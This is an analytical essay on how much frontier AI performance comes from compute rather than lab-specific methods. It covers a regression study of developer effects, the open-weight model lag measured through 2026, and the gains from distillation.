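For the best models, compute matters far more than the developer. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The top model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The top model in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times the compute. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, while effects particular to the two models subtracted 1.3.

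The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, is one of the outside estimates. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's later Grok 4, which is itself speculative. The negative effect for GPT-4.5 might mean that the model was inefficient, or just that the estimate is too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the slope stayed the same, compute would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5.

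As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model of the last period, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5. However, they put V3's compute at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, about 16 times the $4 \times 10^{24}$ that Epoch AI gives for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. They seem to have used all 671 billion of V3's parameters in the $6ND$ rule, although the model uses only 37 billion on each token.

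Counting only V3's 37 billion active parameters puts its training compute at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, only four times that of Llama 2 70B. The contribution of compute then falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the rise in log-odds between the two models. A full correction would also change the slope, because other mixture-of-experts models may have the same problem. The check gives much less support than it seems to. The miscount also helps explain why DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, comes last in the table.

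### What "secret sauce" measures

The two largest of the developer effects that Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce" may have little to do with secrets. Their definition of the term includes the use of teacher models, and the $6ND$ rule doesn't count the teacher's compute.

Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, and it took about one-fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan UL2, an earlier model with a similar score. Mertens and colleagues credit about half of the improvement to the developer and half to shared progress. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly 300 times the figure for Minitron and almost six times the figure for Flan UL2.

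One teacher model can train many students, so counting all of its compute toward Minitron would overstate Minitron's share. Still, a small developer without a good teacher model couldn't have matched Nvidia's result just by learning the company's method.

Microsoft's best-known models of the period were the Phi series, which Ho's review for Epoch AI mentions as an example of what artificial training data can do. Stronger models wrote much of that data, and much of it resembled textbooks and exercises. This should help a small model more on an exam like MMLU-Pro than on a task like repairing a large program. If so, part of Microsoft's 61x comes from compute that others used for the stronger models, and part of it wouldn't show up on a different test.

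The advantage is still real. A company that wants a cheap model to answer exam-style questions would be right to copy Microsoft. But the regression gives no reason to think Microsoft could build a frontier model with 1/61 of a rival's compute.

### Large differences within one company

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After removing the effects of compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Two such models from the same lab and period, using the same compute, might score 78% and 50%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold.

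The spread in efficiency within a single lab counts against the view that organisational culture decides who gains from the tricks. A lab's models come from more or less the same culture, so culture alone can't explain why one is 41 times as efficient as another. The spread is also much larger than the estimated differences between OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anyone who judges a lab's culture by its best model is probably also judging the effects of luck, the model's purpose or its data.

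Some of the differences in efficiency are deliberate. A lab may train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount because the finished model is cheap to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times that amount. Such a model looks inefficient by Mertens and colleagues' measure, although Meta may save more on running it than it spent on the extra training. A model built for writing code can also look inefficient when judged by a general exam.

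The regression also can't measure a lab's improvement relative to its rivals, because each developer gets one fixed effect for the whole sample. Suppose a lab is twice as efficient as a small developer in the first period and 18 times as efficient in the last, with equal numbers of models in each. The regression would estimate a constant 6x advantage and treat the early models as a third as efficient as is normal for the lab and the late ones as three times as efficient, so a change in the lab's culture would appear as variation between its models.

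The regression also can't measure the effect of a trick that stays secret for only six months. Such a trick makes a few models more efficient before rivals learn it, so the regression attributes most of the gain to those particular models or to the field as a whole. Labs seem to guard these short-lived secrets most. The regression can detect only advantages that last for years, and the clearest ones it finds belong to companies that weren't leading at the frontier.

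A supporter of the culture view could reply that culture affects the spread itself, because a well-run lab should have fewer bad models. Someone could test this by comparing the spread at each lab for models with the same purpose, using compute figures that only the labs have.

### When a lab's methods decide its compute

Adding a term for each developer partly answers Whitfill's criticism of estimates that treat labs as equal. But labs still choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

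Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 0.6 to the log-odds. A lab tests two recipes, finds that one is better by 0.3, and gives that one ten times as much compute for its final run. An outsider who sees only compute and scores will find a difference of 0.9 and credit it all to compute. The outsider would then underrate methods, because a developer effect of 0.8 equals the gain from 7.7x as much compute with a slope of 0.9, but 21x with the true slope of 0.6.

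The error is in the opposite direction if labs with better methods use less compute. Developer terms remove only the lasting differences between labs, so they don't correct the error that arises when a lab gives its better recipes more compute.

Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or methods at random. Failing that, researchers could look for something that changes a lab's compute without changing its methods. A late chip delivery might qualify if the lab then trained the same recipe at a smaller scale. An export ban would be a worse choice because a lab that expects a chip shortage may work harder on efficiency.

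### xAI's compute and results

xAI seems a simple test of whether compute is enough. Elon Musk's company built one of the world's largest AI data centres, yet its Grok models haven't established a lead on independent indices.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on it in July 2025, about level with OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, or 7.6 times less. Both estimates are speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

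Ho thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, however, xAI is slightly more efficient than OpenAI and Anthropic. The two don't quite contradict each other, because the regression ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models. But if the apparent order of the labs can change this much with a different sample and different guesses about compute, it isn't good evidence about which lab has the best tricks.

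A data centre's size is also an unreliable guide to the compute used for one model, because the owner may use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, and a new data centre can only help models trained after it opens. Even so, unless the estimates are badly wrong, Grok 4 is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute alone determines how the labs rank.

### Why a shared trick leaves the richest lab ahead

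If all labs were equally efficient, more efficient training would have two effects, according to the model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A given level of performance would cost less, so more developers could afford it (the access effect), and a given budget would buy better performance (the performance effect). Both effects would help rich labs as well as poor ones.

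Suppose training a model to a certain capability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls fourfold each year. A lab with $100 million can afford it after about 20 months, and one with $10 million after about 40. But after those 20 months, a lab with $1 billion can train a model that would cost $10 billion today, so it is still ten times ahead of the $100 million lab in effective compute.

The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, the leading labs had moved on to harder tasks.

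In practice, they expect the rich labs' lead to grow. These labs have raised their spending faster than others, hire many of the best researchers and sometimes design their own chips. The labs also publish less than they used to and keep some improvements to themselves. Some tricks give larger gains to labs with more compute.

Poor labs can still catch up where performance has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so a larger budget could add almost nothing. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a lab with ten times the compute is always ahead by 0.789 in log-odds. That lab scores 69% when the poorer one scores 50%, and 97.7% when the poorer one scores 95%. Most customers would barely notice the second difference, even though the gap in compute is the same.

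Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If a performance measure has an upper limit, the gap between labs on that measure eventually closes, even if the rich lab's compute grows exponentially faster. The gap still eventually closes if rich labs keep some of their improvements secret, as long as shared progress never stops completely.

They also warn that the answer can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. If every step of a task must be right, the first has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the second a task of 693. A company that wants to hand over long projects would see a tenfold difference between two models whose per-step scores look almost equal. So a small gap on a benchmark doesn't prove that a poor lab has caught up in what matters.

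### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models offer a rough test of this picture, because many of their developers have much less compute than the leading closed labs. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points.

The newest figures are from December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the first closed model with an equal or better score to the date an open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open model had passed it by 3 December, so the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

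The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. Amazon owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has far more chips than Moonshot, yet its model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's. We don't know how much compute Amazon used for Ergo or whether it tried to build a frontier model, but this is another case in which the company with more chips didn't produce the better model.

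Other measures give longer lags:

- On tests of hacking skill, the best open model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- On photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which test spatial reasoning, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- The forum essay *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for. It suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

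Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models in September, based on the length of tasks they can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in Mozilla's fit this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. But the gap grew slightly between Epoch AI's two estimates, so I wouldn't extend Mozilla's curves that far.

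All these lags are measured between public releases. A closed lab may have had its model for months before releasing it, which would make the true gap longer. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) also points out that a single number doesn't show which skills the open models lack.

### Whether a lab can make up a tenfold gap

A lag of four months is surprisingly short for labs with so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, on $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is about one-eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which came out more than five months earlier and scored only 1.8 points higher.

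*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about 10x a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be a year behind if all labs were equally efficient. The open labs' four-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of $10^{4/12}$, or 2.2x, so they have somehow made up a factor of about 4.6.

In his Epoch AI essay on copying and compute, Ho considers how labs with less compute might catch up. His main point is that a method closes the gap only if it helps these labs more than it helps labs with more compute, which is one reason he doubts that copying is enough.

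Labs with less compute might invent better tricks, because a shortage of chips forces them to be efficient and they can take risks that a lab with more compute wouldn't take with an enormous training run. But labs with more compute can test more ideas. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Distillation is different, because the lab with the weaker model gains most from it. It also needs surprisingly little data. Ho says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its conversations with Claude. A model with 32 billion parameters can train on 4 billion tokens for about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than R1 took. (That leaves out the compute for the smaller model's own pretraining, which is much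 larger.)

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

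The 14-billion-parameter model keeps most of R1's ability in mathematics, but the smallest model loses most of it. The smallest also does only slightly better than guessing on the four-option science questions. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model could keep its teacher's broad range of abilities at a hundredth of the size.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. For the distilled Qwen models, Ho finds that the savings in pretraining compute were severalfold on the science questions and several orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems. For a broader range of tasks, he cites Ai2's Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so he treats 6x as an upper limit on the gain from distillation in that case.

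He tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning in many settings.

If distillation is worth about 5x to the open labs, it accounts for the whole factor of 4.6 they have made up, and the closed labs' other methods would be only about 1.1 times as good as the open labs'. If public benchmarks understate the lag and it is really seven or eight months, the open labs have made up a factor of only about 2.4, and the closed labs' other methods could be about twice as good. At 4x a year, those secret methods would give the closed labs a six-month lead.

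These figures are rough, and the tenfold compute gap is the weakest part of the calculation. If the closed labs used 20 times as much compute, the open labs would have made up a gap twice as large, and even with a lag of seven or eight months, the closed labs' other methods would be no better than the open labs'. The closed labs could have a private advantage of 10x or more only if distillation were worth far more than Ho thinks, or if they used much less compute than outsiders believe.
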